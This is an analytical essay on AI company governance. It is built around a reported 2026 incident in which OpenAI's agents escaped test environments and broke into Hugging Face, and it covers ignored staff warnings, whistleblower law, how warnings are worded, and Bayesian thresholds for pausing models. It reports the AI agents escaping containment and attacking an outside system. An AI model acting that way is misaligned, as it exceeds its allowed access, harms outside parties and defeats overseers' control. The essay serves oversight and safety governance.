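In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives decided not to act on the warning. They replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that the company added no security measures, according to the passage quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

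The newspaper saw the messages, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. The executives replied about the schedule but did not answer the question about monitoring. They may have had a better answer that they did not write down, but nobody could check it.

More signs followed in late May when, by OpenAI's own account, staff saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The breach came in July. There is no evidence that OpenAI's staff had come to think of escapes as normal, the way NASA came to accept O-ring damage. In late October, the company said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the events, raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That suggests the two employees had asked for something useful, but a replay is an easy test because the people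 who built the monitors already knew what had happened.

Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not deeply involved (凤凰网, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 2026, a Chinese summary of the same reporting). Marcus argues that the board should be liable if it now leaves management in place. How much blame the directors deserve for the breach itself depends on whether anyone had shown them the e-mails.

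### What OpenAI's board knew before November 2023

OpenAI's directors had complained about missing information before. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. In a memo to staff, the company said that his "lack of transparency" had undermined the board's ability to supervise it, according to Dawn's *Hundreds of OpenAI staff threaten exodus in support of ex-CEO* (2023). Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, denied that the board had dismissed Altman over safety. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

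Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Toner was a party to the dispute, and OpenAI's new chair replied by pointing to the review's findings.

The evidence is firmer for a test in India, where Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tried out an early version of GPT-4 before a safety board run jointly by the two companies had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it to the New York Times. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, raised the test in a letter to Altman in 2024. According to Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, OpenAI's directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting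 at which nobody had mentioned the test.

The best-known story from that month has the weakest support. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board never received one. Even Reuters' sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, as The Japan Times (2023) also reported. The story is too poorly supported to cite as a case of a capability warning that reached a board and led it to act. There is better evidence that directors learned about releases and safety approvals late or by luck.

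### The channels that exist now

OpenAI has two formal routes for a warning, the Safety Advisory Group and a separate response plan for incidents. Under the plan, as OpenAI describes it, staff decide whether a reported event counts as a safety incident, grade its severity and notify the relevant internal teams. The company's public description gives no deadline for any of these steps and doesn't specify how severe an incident must be before the board hears of it. The plan also suits events better than suspicions, because a researcher who thinks a model has become more capable has no incident to report.

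Since 2024, OpenAI has also had an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which the board announced along with the results of the law firm's review.

It is less clear what happened to the Preparedness team, which did much of the testing for severe risks. OpenAI denies having disbanded it. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the company dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups. But software wrote that summary from press articles, so it is not independent confirmation. A version of OpenAI's governance framework from before August 2026 still refers to a Head of Preparedness. The dispute matters because a researcher with a worrying result needs to know whom to send it to, and after a reorganisation nobody may be reading messages sent to the address she has.

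Since 2024, Anthropic's scaling policy has allowed staff to report possible non-compliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation, and reports about the officer's conduct go to a member of the board. This gives staff a second route, but only for reporting breaches of the policy, and a model can be dangerous even when everyone has complied. A warning about capabilities that doesn't allege a breach would go to the same officer, who also approves releases.

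### Do reporting systems work?

Research on corporate hotlines gives some reason to build more of them. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch obtained more than a million internal reports from the largest American provider of such systems. Companies whose staff used the system more heavily, by one standard deviation, had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

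A board that receives few warnings should not be reassured, because staff may be staying silent out of distrust in the system. The study cannot prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reporting and get sued less. Most reports to these hotlines also concern matters such as harassment, theft or conflicts of interest. Managers usually know what evidence to look for in those cases, but they are less likely to know when the report is about a strange test score.

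Many hotlines fail for simpler reasons. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies as if he had misconduct to report. About a fifth had an obstacle to reporting, such as a dead telephone line, a wrong web address or an e-mail that bounced. These companies had presumably told their boards that they had a hotline. An AI company could test its own hotline the same way in an afternoon.

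### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff also judge a channel by what happens to people who speak up. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in independently.

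The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Korbak said the company had told him, though never in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. She said it had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the press and said colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the decision the next day, citing “a thorough investigation” (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

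On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Casar had already called OpenAI's answers about the break-in “insufficient” because the company had not released its logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also complained that the company's August reply to Congress had left out the two employees' earlier warnings.

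OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that their raising safety concerns played no part. It reportedly acted after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak but also with ordinary caution, and because they are deleted, little is left for anyone to check.

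In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said he had sent directors a memo about weak security, and that the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

A company that holds dangerous models has good reason to punish leaks, and OpenAI may be right about all four people. But colleagues who cannot see the evidence know only that people who raised concerns or worked with outsiders lost their jobs, and some will conclude that doing the same could get them fired. OpenAI could have reduced that fear by letting someone independent examine the evidence beforehand and tell the staff whether it supported the dismissals.

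### What whistleblower law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. An ambiguous warning about a capability often involves no breach, so a researcher needs to know whether the law covers an honest suspicion of danger.

| Law | Who is protected | If the evidence is uncertain | If no law is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Covered, with reasonable cause for the belief | Covered if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic in scale |
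| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Anyone who learned of the matter through work, including contractors | Covered, with reasonable grounds for the belief | Mostly not covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Employees and contractors | Covered, if the person acts in good faith | Covered if the employer failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

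Suppose a researcher sees a model pass several hacking tests that it failed a month ago, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it has become dangerous. SB 53 is the best law in force for her because it explicitly covers danger as well as illegality. But the danger must be "specific and substantial", which is a hard standard to meet with a 20% suspicion, and courts have had little time to interpret it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A software engineer who noticed the same result by chance might not be a covered employee.

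Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to a manager with authority over the employee, and to a covered colleague who has the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside research groups, so an employee who took a suspicion to a friend at a safety organisation would have a weak claim to protection. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That test is demanding, but a company that had documented her own breaches of its rules could still meet it.

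SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A warning would then reach the board, though possibly three months late.

European law protects more kinds of people but covers fewer subjects. It covers reasonable suspicions of breaches that have happened or very probably will, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, the researcher could report that her company was failing to assess this one. She would be much less protected if she reported only that the model frightened her. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it.

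The American bill, introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, fits an ambiguous warning better. It would make failing to respond properly to a danger a violation, even if the danger broke no other law. The danger would still have to be substantial and specific. Lawmakers cannot easily remove that condition, because the law would then protect every complaint. But with it in place, protection for the most uncertain warnings depends on the company's own rules.

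### A workable route to the board

A company could go further than these laws, starting with a second route past line management. Researchers should be able to send warnings to a small office that answers to the board's safety committee, and no executive should be able to intercept them. Similarly, when staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagree with a safety decision, the agency appoints a panel to review the disagreement, with one member chosen from a list the dissenter proposes. The company should also state in writing which outsiders staff may speak to, starting with any embedded evaluator, and what they may share. Staff would then not have to guess where the limits lay. Korbak, for example, says he only did his job.

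Each warning also needs a deadline for a reply. American diplomats who object to policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel are normally promised a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. That is too slow for AI. OpenAI needed only days to form its first view of Astra, and the July break-in came at most about seven weeks after the escapes of late May. One working day to acknowledge a warning and three to answer it would be reasonable. The answer should come from someone with the power to restrict the model and should address the researcher's point. "We need more data" should be acceptable only with a named test, a date for the result and a decision about how to restrict the model until then. If the deadline passes without an answer, the warning should go to the committee automatically.

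Some matters should reach the board even if management thinks them mistaken:

- A model has escaped its test environment or attacked an outside system, whatever the cause.
- Someone with direct knowledge of the evidence has written that a model may have crossed a capability threshold, or that nobody is monitoring it properly, and an executive has decided to carry on regardless.
- An executive has overruled the internal safety group.
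- The company wants to dismiss or discipline someone who raised a warning in the past year.

Management can add its own view, but the directors should get the original text. Under these rules, OpenAI's board would have seen the two e-mails and the escapes in May.

Directors could receive too many warnings to review. They have little time, as Betts knew from experience, and anyone with a grudge could force a disputed warning onto their agenda. The committee could limit each case to the original warning and a one-page reply, and count how many warnings turned out to matter. If there were still too many, it could set a stricter threshold, knowing what kinds of warnings it would no longer read.

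## Wording a warning and hearing it properly

A warning can reach the board quickly and still fail because the directors misread it. Few directors are likely to be specialists in hacking or biology, so they depend on the warning's author to tell them what may be true, how likely it is, how good the evidence is, what would change the estimate and when they have to decide. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, similarly advises people who write public warnings of floods and fires to name the source of the warning, the hazard, its expected consequences and the exact area at risk, because incomplete, ambiguous or overly technical messages can delay decisions.

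### How much "possible" can mean

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department planner asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* in 1964.

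Kent and a colleague tried to assign a fixed meaning to each phrase. They began with 11 phrases, decided that nobody could tell so many grades apart, and settled on five. "Almost certain" stood for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. They reserved "possible" for something important whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives such as "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. Kent added that a reader who meets too many trivial possibilities will stop noticing the important ones.

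In AI companies, "we cannot rule it out" serves the same purpose as Kent's "possible". The phrase is honest when nobody can estimate the probability of the danger. But a researcher who has run tests for a week can usually estimate it at least roughly, and she should include that estimate in her warning.

Kent noticed that his own table could mislead readers, and his only remedy was to use more words. If an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance of something serious and calls it "improbable", the reader will probably feel reassured, even though a risk that high is alarming.

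Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought his effort gave language a false precision and that many readers, being poets too, would not notice an author's careful distinctions. Later measurements partly support both sides. In a survey in the 1960s, most analysts and most policy officials put "unlikely" at around 20%, so people who use such words every day can come to share a meaning. There was less agreement on words about time. "The next few years" meant two to three years to 19% of respondents, two to four to 30%, and two to five to 34%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested members of the public in 24 countries on the probability words in United Nations climate reports. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, but printing the numbers beside each word narrowed the gap. A board is more like the public than like a group of analysts,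 so a warning to a board should include the number.

### The American scale

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale for expressing likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203, requires them to choose their terms from one of two sets.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
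| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments complains in The Cipher Brief that hardly any of them used this scale, and that it asks analysts to make distinctions that are too fine. The complaint is fair for the middle of the table, because nobody can tell a 54% chance of some human decision from a 56% one. At the lower end, the bands are arguably too wide. "Very unlikely" covers both 6% and 19%, and a board might accept the first risk but refuse the second. A 40% chance that a model can break into hospitals is "unlikely" on this scale, which is Kent's trap again. A researcher who can't distinguish 31% from 34% can often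 distinguish 3% from 30%, and a round number preserves that difference.

The rest of the directive is at least as useful to someone drafting an internal warning. Under it, analysts should put the main message first, separate what they observed from what they assume, and discuss other explanations. They should explain how their judgement differs from the previous one and name the developments that would change it. They must not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

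### Likelihood and confidence

The directive separates likelihood (how probable the event is) from confidence (how good the grounds for that estimate are). Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has just found a bent coin may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the person with the bent coin should expect to revise that figure after a few tosses.

Readers often confuse confidence with likelihood. In their 2007 estimate on Iran, American intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and many readers would take that phrase for a probability. Wheaton uses an estimate on Iran in *Looking at the Fine Print* to argue for a shared vocabulary. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

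Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, reviewed the practice in 2019 and found that this rule had not ended the confusion. An earlier version of the directive had required analysts to state their confidence but had not defined the term. All the agencies looked mainly at the quality of their sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions or the chance of deception, and most reports seemed to be rated "moderate". In the researchers' invented example, analysts can sensibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in that judgment. But it makes no sense for them to call an invasion almost certain and say they have low confidence, because poor grounds can't justify near certainty.

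Directors need to know how confident an author is mainly because confidence indicates how far her estimate could move. She can tell them this directly by naming a test and giving the estimate she would hold after each result. If a clean result would lower her estimate from 30% to 10%, the test is worth running, but if it would lower it only to 28%, more testing of that kind will not help the board decide.

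### How close the author should be to the board

In Western intelligence services, analysts traditionally say what is happening and leaders decide what to do. This separation is meant to prevent politicisation, in which an analyst bends a judgement to please a leader or push a policy. ICD 203 says that analysis must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy". It also provides an ombuds, a senior official with no other post in that office, who hears analysts' complaints in confidence.

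A warning fits this arrangement badly, because its author wants somebody to act. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, studied the literature and consulted practitioners, and concluded that warnings are meant to persuade. An analyst who warns is therefore arguing for some kind of action, regardless of the rules. Proctor repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former national security adviser: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." He also reports that Jack Davis of the CIA wanted analysts to work closely with policy officials and understand their situation, so that warnings would address decisions those officials could take. Dahl, writing about COVID-19, thought analysts must be ready to push harder when nobody seems to be listening.

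This duty must have some limit. Grønning and Stenslie, who edited the case studies that Proctor reviewed, distinguish a service's failure to detect and report a threat from leaders' failure to act on a warning they have heard. On that view, Kissinger's retort puts too much of the burden on the analyst. An author who believes she has failed unless the board acts will also be tempted to raise her numbers.

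Closeness to decision-makers is a particular risk in an AI company, because researchers hold shares, know the release date and work for the executives whose plans a warning would upset. But a researcher who knows nothing about those plans cannot say when her warning would be too late. She should know the board's calendar and options in detail, and insist that it decide by a certain date. If she also wants to recommend a measure, she should do so on a separate page, so that directors can oppose it without disputing the evidence. Managers may disagree with her estimate in writing, but they should not edit it.

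### What makes a warning persuasive

Betts blamed most failures on the people who receive warnings. In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto are less sure. They studied how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations handled warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The warnings came from analysts, diplomats, journalists and aid organisations. Whether a warning persuaded anyone depended on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the source and the recipient. In their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, they argue that earlier research had counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were.

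Meyer and Otto's article *How to warn* distinguishes signs of trouble from actual warnings. A researcher who posts a worrying graph in a busy chat channel has shared a sign. She and her manager may later sincerely disagree about whether anyone warned the company. The article adds that a warning's effect depends on its content, its delivery and the credibility of its source.

Credibility is hard to build during a crisis, so directors could meet the people who run the dangerous-capability tests a few times a year, when nothing is wrong, and learn who tends to overstate. Without these meetings, directors will probably trust an executive they know well over a tester they have never met, even if the tester has better evidence.

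### Sources with a motive

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The warning could be both true and good publicity. He also had a motive, because his company sells a competing product.

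ICD 203 tells analysts to describe a source's motives and possible bias but doesn't tell them to discard the report. Kent describes an old system that grades each military attaché's report with a letter for the source and a number for the content, such as C-3. A report from a doubtful source can therefore still get a high grade for content if others have confirmed it. The same separation works for AI warnings. If the people who maintain a piece of software can reproduce a flaw, it doesn't matter who gains from its discovery. Motive matters for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how close the next model is to something worse.

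A reader can ask whether the source of a warning would have given it even if there were no danger. A company that wants attention might well give the warning anyway. It is less likely to give up months of sales for attention, though it could be short of computing power and want an excuse not to sell. A rival that calls for a slowdown may just be behind, so its warning deserves more weight if it offers to accept the same limits and inspections.

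*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, analyses the problem mathematically. It assumes two competing AI companies, each with a private early warning system. Each must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. The model has two main results:

- The companies fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which they stay on their existing course. Each is afraid of losing its place in the race, so it sets the level of risk at which it would act too high. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring about joint action.
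- A company that discloses selectively, to make a danger look more severe, can destroy trust in all the evidence the two share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it for itself.

Selective reporting badly weakens a warning. If a company shows a rival three alarming test results, the rival can't tell whether they came from three tests or thirty, and it will assume thirty if it suspects the company of choosing them. The company would do better to share every result, including those that aren't alarming, with enough detail for the rival to run the tests on its own model.

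Ding assumes the opposite, that everyone believes the warning, and still finds a problem. The warning proves that the danger is real, but it also suggests that the company issuing it is ahead. Suppose that 60% of companies that find such a danger are ahead, and that a rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the company issuing the warning is ahead. If rivals always sped up after a warning, so many leading companies would keep quiet that this chance would fall below 50%, and rivals would no longer gain by speeding up. The rival therefore speeds up some of the time, and the companies with the largest lead are the most likely to stay silent. Ding also finds that if a company's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even though rivals may speed up. Outside rewards such as subsidies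 can remove that guarantee.

Other models of AI races are also discouraging. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster does not slow the race unless it changes what the companies stand to gain or lose, and it can speed the race up if each believes its own odds are better than its rival's. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model in which greater transparency between moderately trusting rivals can at first make things worse, because each loses less by waiting until it sees the other stop. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he also has an interest in the subject.

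These results are theoretical, and Ding says public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Still, the results give a board reason to consider what a competitor will infer from a warning before publishing it.

### A vague alarm, rewritten

The following example is invented. A researcher writes to her manager: "The new model is getting scary at hacking. There's a serious possibility it's dangerous, and people upstairs don't get it. We need to slow down." Nobody could act on this message or show it to be wrong. The same researcher could send the board's safety committee a single page:

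> The committee must decide by noon on Thursday whether to give Model K to 400 engineers, with internet access, on Friday as planned. As of 9 a.m. on Monday, the estimated chance that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help is 30%, up from 5% last month. On Saturday it broke into 6 of 20 test networks that copy the defences of real companies, while the previous model managed 1. Two of the six break-ins used software flaws that the testers had not known about. Confidence in the estimate is low because one team ran the test once, nobody was defending the networks, and the testers gave the model a map of each. The model may also have seen published solutions to the other four break-ins in training. A second team can repeat the test on ten new networks, without maps, but the result may not arrive until next Tuesday, after the committee's deadline. If the model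 breaks into two or more, the estimate will rise to about 60%; otherwise it will fall to about 10%. If the ability is real, a careless instruction or a misbehaving agent could lead to break-ins at other companies. The author designed the test and has argued for slower releases. A colleague who read the same transcripts puts the chance at 10%, mainly because of the maps.

A director can use the figures to check the author's reasoning. An estimate of 30% now, which will rise to 60% if the second test goes badly and fall to 10% if it goes well, implies a 40% chance that it goes badly, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If the author says in conversation that she is almost sure the test will go badly, her real estimate is much higher than 30%.

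People will repeat the 30% figure without the rest of the page. Kent's office once had to produce tables that were mostly guesswork, and it printed a caution in red across them in case they became separated from the text. A company secretary could similarly refuse to circulate the figure without the paragraph on confidence.

A director who has read the page should ask the author and her colleague a few questions:

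- How many other tests has the team run on this model, and what did they find?
- Is the 30% the chance that the model has the ability, or the chance that somebody gets hurt?
- What does the colleague who says 10% think the author has got wrong, and what is her answer?
- What would the transcripts look like if the model had only memorised solutions?
- Could the model do badly on Tuesday's test for some reason other than lack of ability?
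- What could happen between Friday and Tuesday that the company could not undo?

### How recipients get it wrong

Leaders often ask for certainty. Kent recalled that when analysts said a question was impossible to answer, their superiors asked what they were being paid for. A director who asks "Are you sure?" will get a no from any honest researcher, and the meeting may then move on as if the warning had been withdrawn. She could instead ask her fellow directors how high the estimate would have to be before the company delayed Friday's plan.

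Some leaders look for a more agreeable expert. Kent's customers would tell his analysts that if the analysts declined to give an estimate, the customers would get one from people who knew far less. A second opinion is valuable when the board chooses the expert for their knowledge, gives them the full evidence and commits to reading the answer whatever it is. An executive who consults three people and forwards only the calmest reply is withholding evidence from the board. The minutes should therefore list everyone consulted, with their estimates.

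Directors also tend to treat the absence of proof as reassurance. The second team's failure to find the ability means little until the directors know how likely that team was to find it if the model had it. Finding nothing after two hours with the wrong tools should barely lower the estimated chance that the model has the ability, but finding nothing after four days of serious effort should lower it a good deal. A researcher who refuses to lower her estimate after the longer search repeats the mistake of the analysts who took Iraq's empty warehouses as evidence of skilful hiding.

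King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) reports Meyer's hope that research on warnings will make it easier to hold leaders to account when they reject claims from trustworthy sources. A board can make that possible by writing down its own estimate on the day it considers the warning, and why that estimate differs from the one in the warning. If the warning puts the chance at 30% and the directors put it at 5%, they should be able to say which piece of evidence they doubt.

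## Deciding how much evidence justifies which measure

Two directors who put the chance of danger at 5% and 30% may still vote for the same measure, because a precaution with few drawbacks can make sense at either figure. Both need to know how far a test result should move their estimates, and how likely the danger must be before a measure is worth its drawbacks. Doctors and engineers face the same problem with scans and alarms, and the calculations they use are short enough to do in a board meeting.

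### Accuracy and the alarm

Signal detection theory is the study of how to tell a signal from noise when the two can look alike. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with an invented test for the eye disease glaucoma. In the example, healthy eyes have a pressure between 0 and 40, and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 20 or above finds 90% of the cases but wrongly diagnoses half of the healthy patients. If she raises the cut-off to 35, she wrongly diagnoses very few healthy patients but misses more than half of the sick ones.

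How much the two groups overlap depends on the test. The doctor chooses the cut-off, but moving it to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. To reduce both, she needs better evidence, such as a test that measures something other than pressure. Some overlap will probably remain. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) makes this point about the algorithms that select air passengers for extra screening.

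Model K, the invented model from the previous section, broke into 6 of 20 test networks. A harmless model might score 6 because it had memorised published solutions, and a dangerous one might score 2 because the testers prompted it badly. Staff who want to raise the alarm at 3 break-ins and staff who want to raise it at 10 may agree about how good the test is but disagree about whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. Testers have no special expertise in that question, so the board should settle it.

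A lower cut-off can produce a surprising number of false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) compares two cut-offs for following up a breast X-ray. If doctors act when the chance of cancer is at least 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act at 2%, they find 95 and falsely alarm 50. Because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, the lower cut-off adds many more false alarms than detected cancers. If one woman in 100 has cancer, screening 10,000 women at the lower cut-off would find 15 more cancers and cause 2,970 more false alarms.

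The right cut-off therefore depends on how common the condition is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) argue in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that researchers usually study only ambiguous signals or only uncertain payoffs, although a decision such as whether to order a biopsy involves both.

Institutions also forget to move the cut-off when the stakes change. Early HIV tests screened donated blood, where a false alarm wasted a pint of blood. According to Swets and colleagues, laboratories then used the same cut-offs to diagnose people, even though a false alarm now frightened a patient and led to more testing. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by reusing a test score it chose for deciding when a product needs an extra filter. That score is probably far too low to justify stopping a training run.

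### From an alarm to a probability

The numbers from here through the discussion of objections are invented, and a board would have to substitute its own. Suppose that 2% of new models have a certain dangerous capability, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test flags 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 16 in 114 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%. Many people would guess about 80%, because they forget how many safe models there are.

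Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up when the danger is real than when it is not. For this test it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. A 2% base rate is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 8 gives 8 to 49, which is a probability of 8 in 57, or about 14%.

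Suppose that a second test of the same strength also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the second alarm multiplies the odds by 8 again, bringing them to 64 to 49, a probability of 57%. But if both tests use leaked problems, a harmless model that passed one by reciting answers would probably pass the other too. If the second alarm only doubles the odds, they rise to 16 to 49, a probability of 25%.

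A board that treated the flawed pair of tests as independent would believe the danger was more likely than not, when its probability was one in four. Swets and colleagues warn against counting the same information twice in this way. The same error can occur with people, including Axios's two dozen sources if many of them had heard about the same result. Testers can make a second test more independent, and doing so is usually worth the effort.

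A clean result is also evidence. The test finds nothing in 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.22. If one alarm has raised the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to 14% and an independent second test then finds nothing, the probability falls to 3.5%, which is still above the original 2%.

### The probability at which a measure pays

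In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* describes their answer as the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good. A board can find the same point for any measure. The measure costs C whether or not the danger is real, and averts an expected loss of L if it is. It pays when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

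p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

The action threshold is C ÷ L, where C is the cost of a measure and L is the expected loss it averts if the model is dangerous. A measure is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds this threshold. Suppose a two-week pause costs $50 million in lost time and revenue and averts $1.5 billion of expected loss. Its threshold is 50 ÷ 1,500, or 3.3%. If a full stop, which means abandoning the model, costs $1 billion and averts $4 billion, its threshold is 25%.

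Medical papers often use a different formula for the threshold. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes it as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Both formulas give the same threshold. For the pause, B is $1,450 million, because the company still pays for the pause when the danger is real, and H is $50 million. B is 29 times H, so the threshold is again 1 in 30, or 3.3%.

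At 26%, a pause is better than a full stop, though a full stop is still better than doing nothing. The stop costs $950 million more than the pause and averts $2,500 million more in harm if the danger is real, so it is the better measure only when the probability of danger is above 950 ÷ 2,500, or 38%. A board should therefore compare each measure with the next cheaper one, because comparing a stop only with doing nothing would lead it to stop at too low a probability.

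The table gives the expected gain or loss from each measure compared with doing nothing, in millions of dollars. The figures are calculated from the unrounded probabilities, then rounded to the nearest ten.

| Evidence | Chance of danger | Two-week pause | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 2% | −20 | −920 |
| One alarm | 14% | +160 | −440 |
| Two alarms with shared flaws | 25% | +320 | −20 |
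| Two independent alarms | 57% | +800 | +1,270 |

The board should pause after one alarm and stop after two independent alarms. If the second alarm shares the flaws of the first, the board should still only pause.

On the same figures, starting from a 2% base rate, evidence justifies the pause if it is about 1.7 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. It must be 30 times as likely to justify a stop instead. Almost any respectable test can meet the lower standard, but few could meet the higher one alone, so a single alarm will probably not give a board grounds for a stop.

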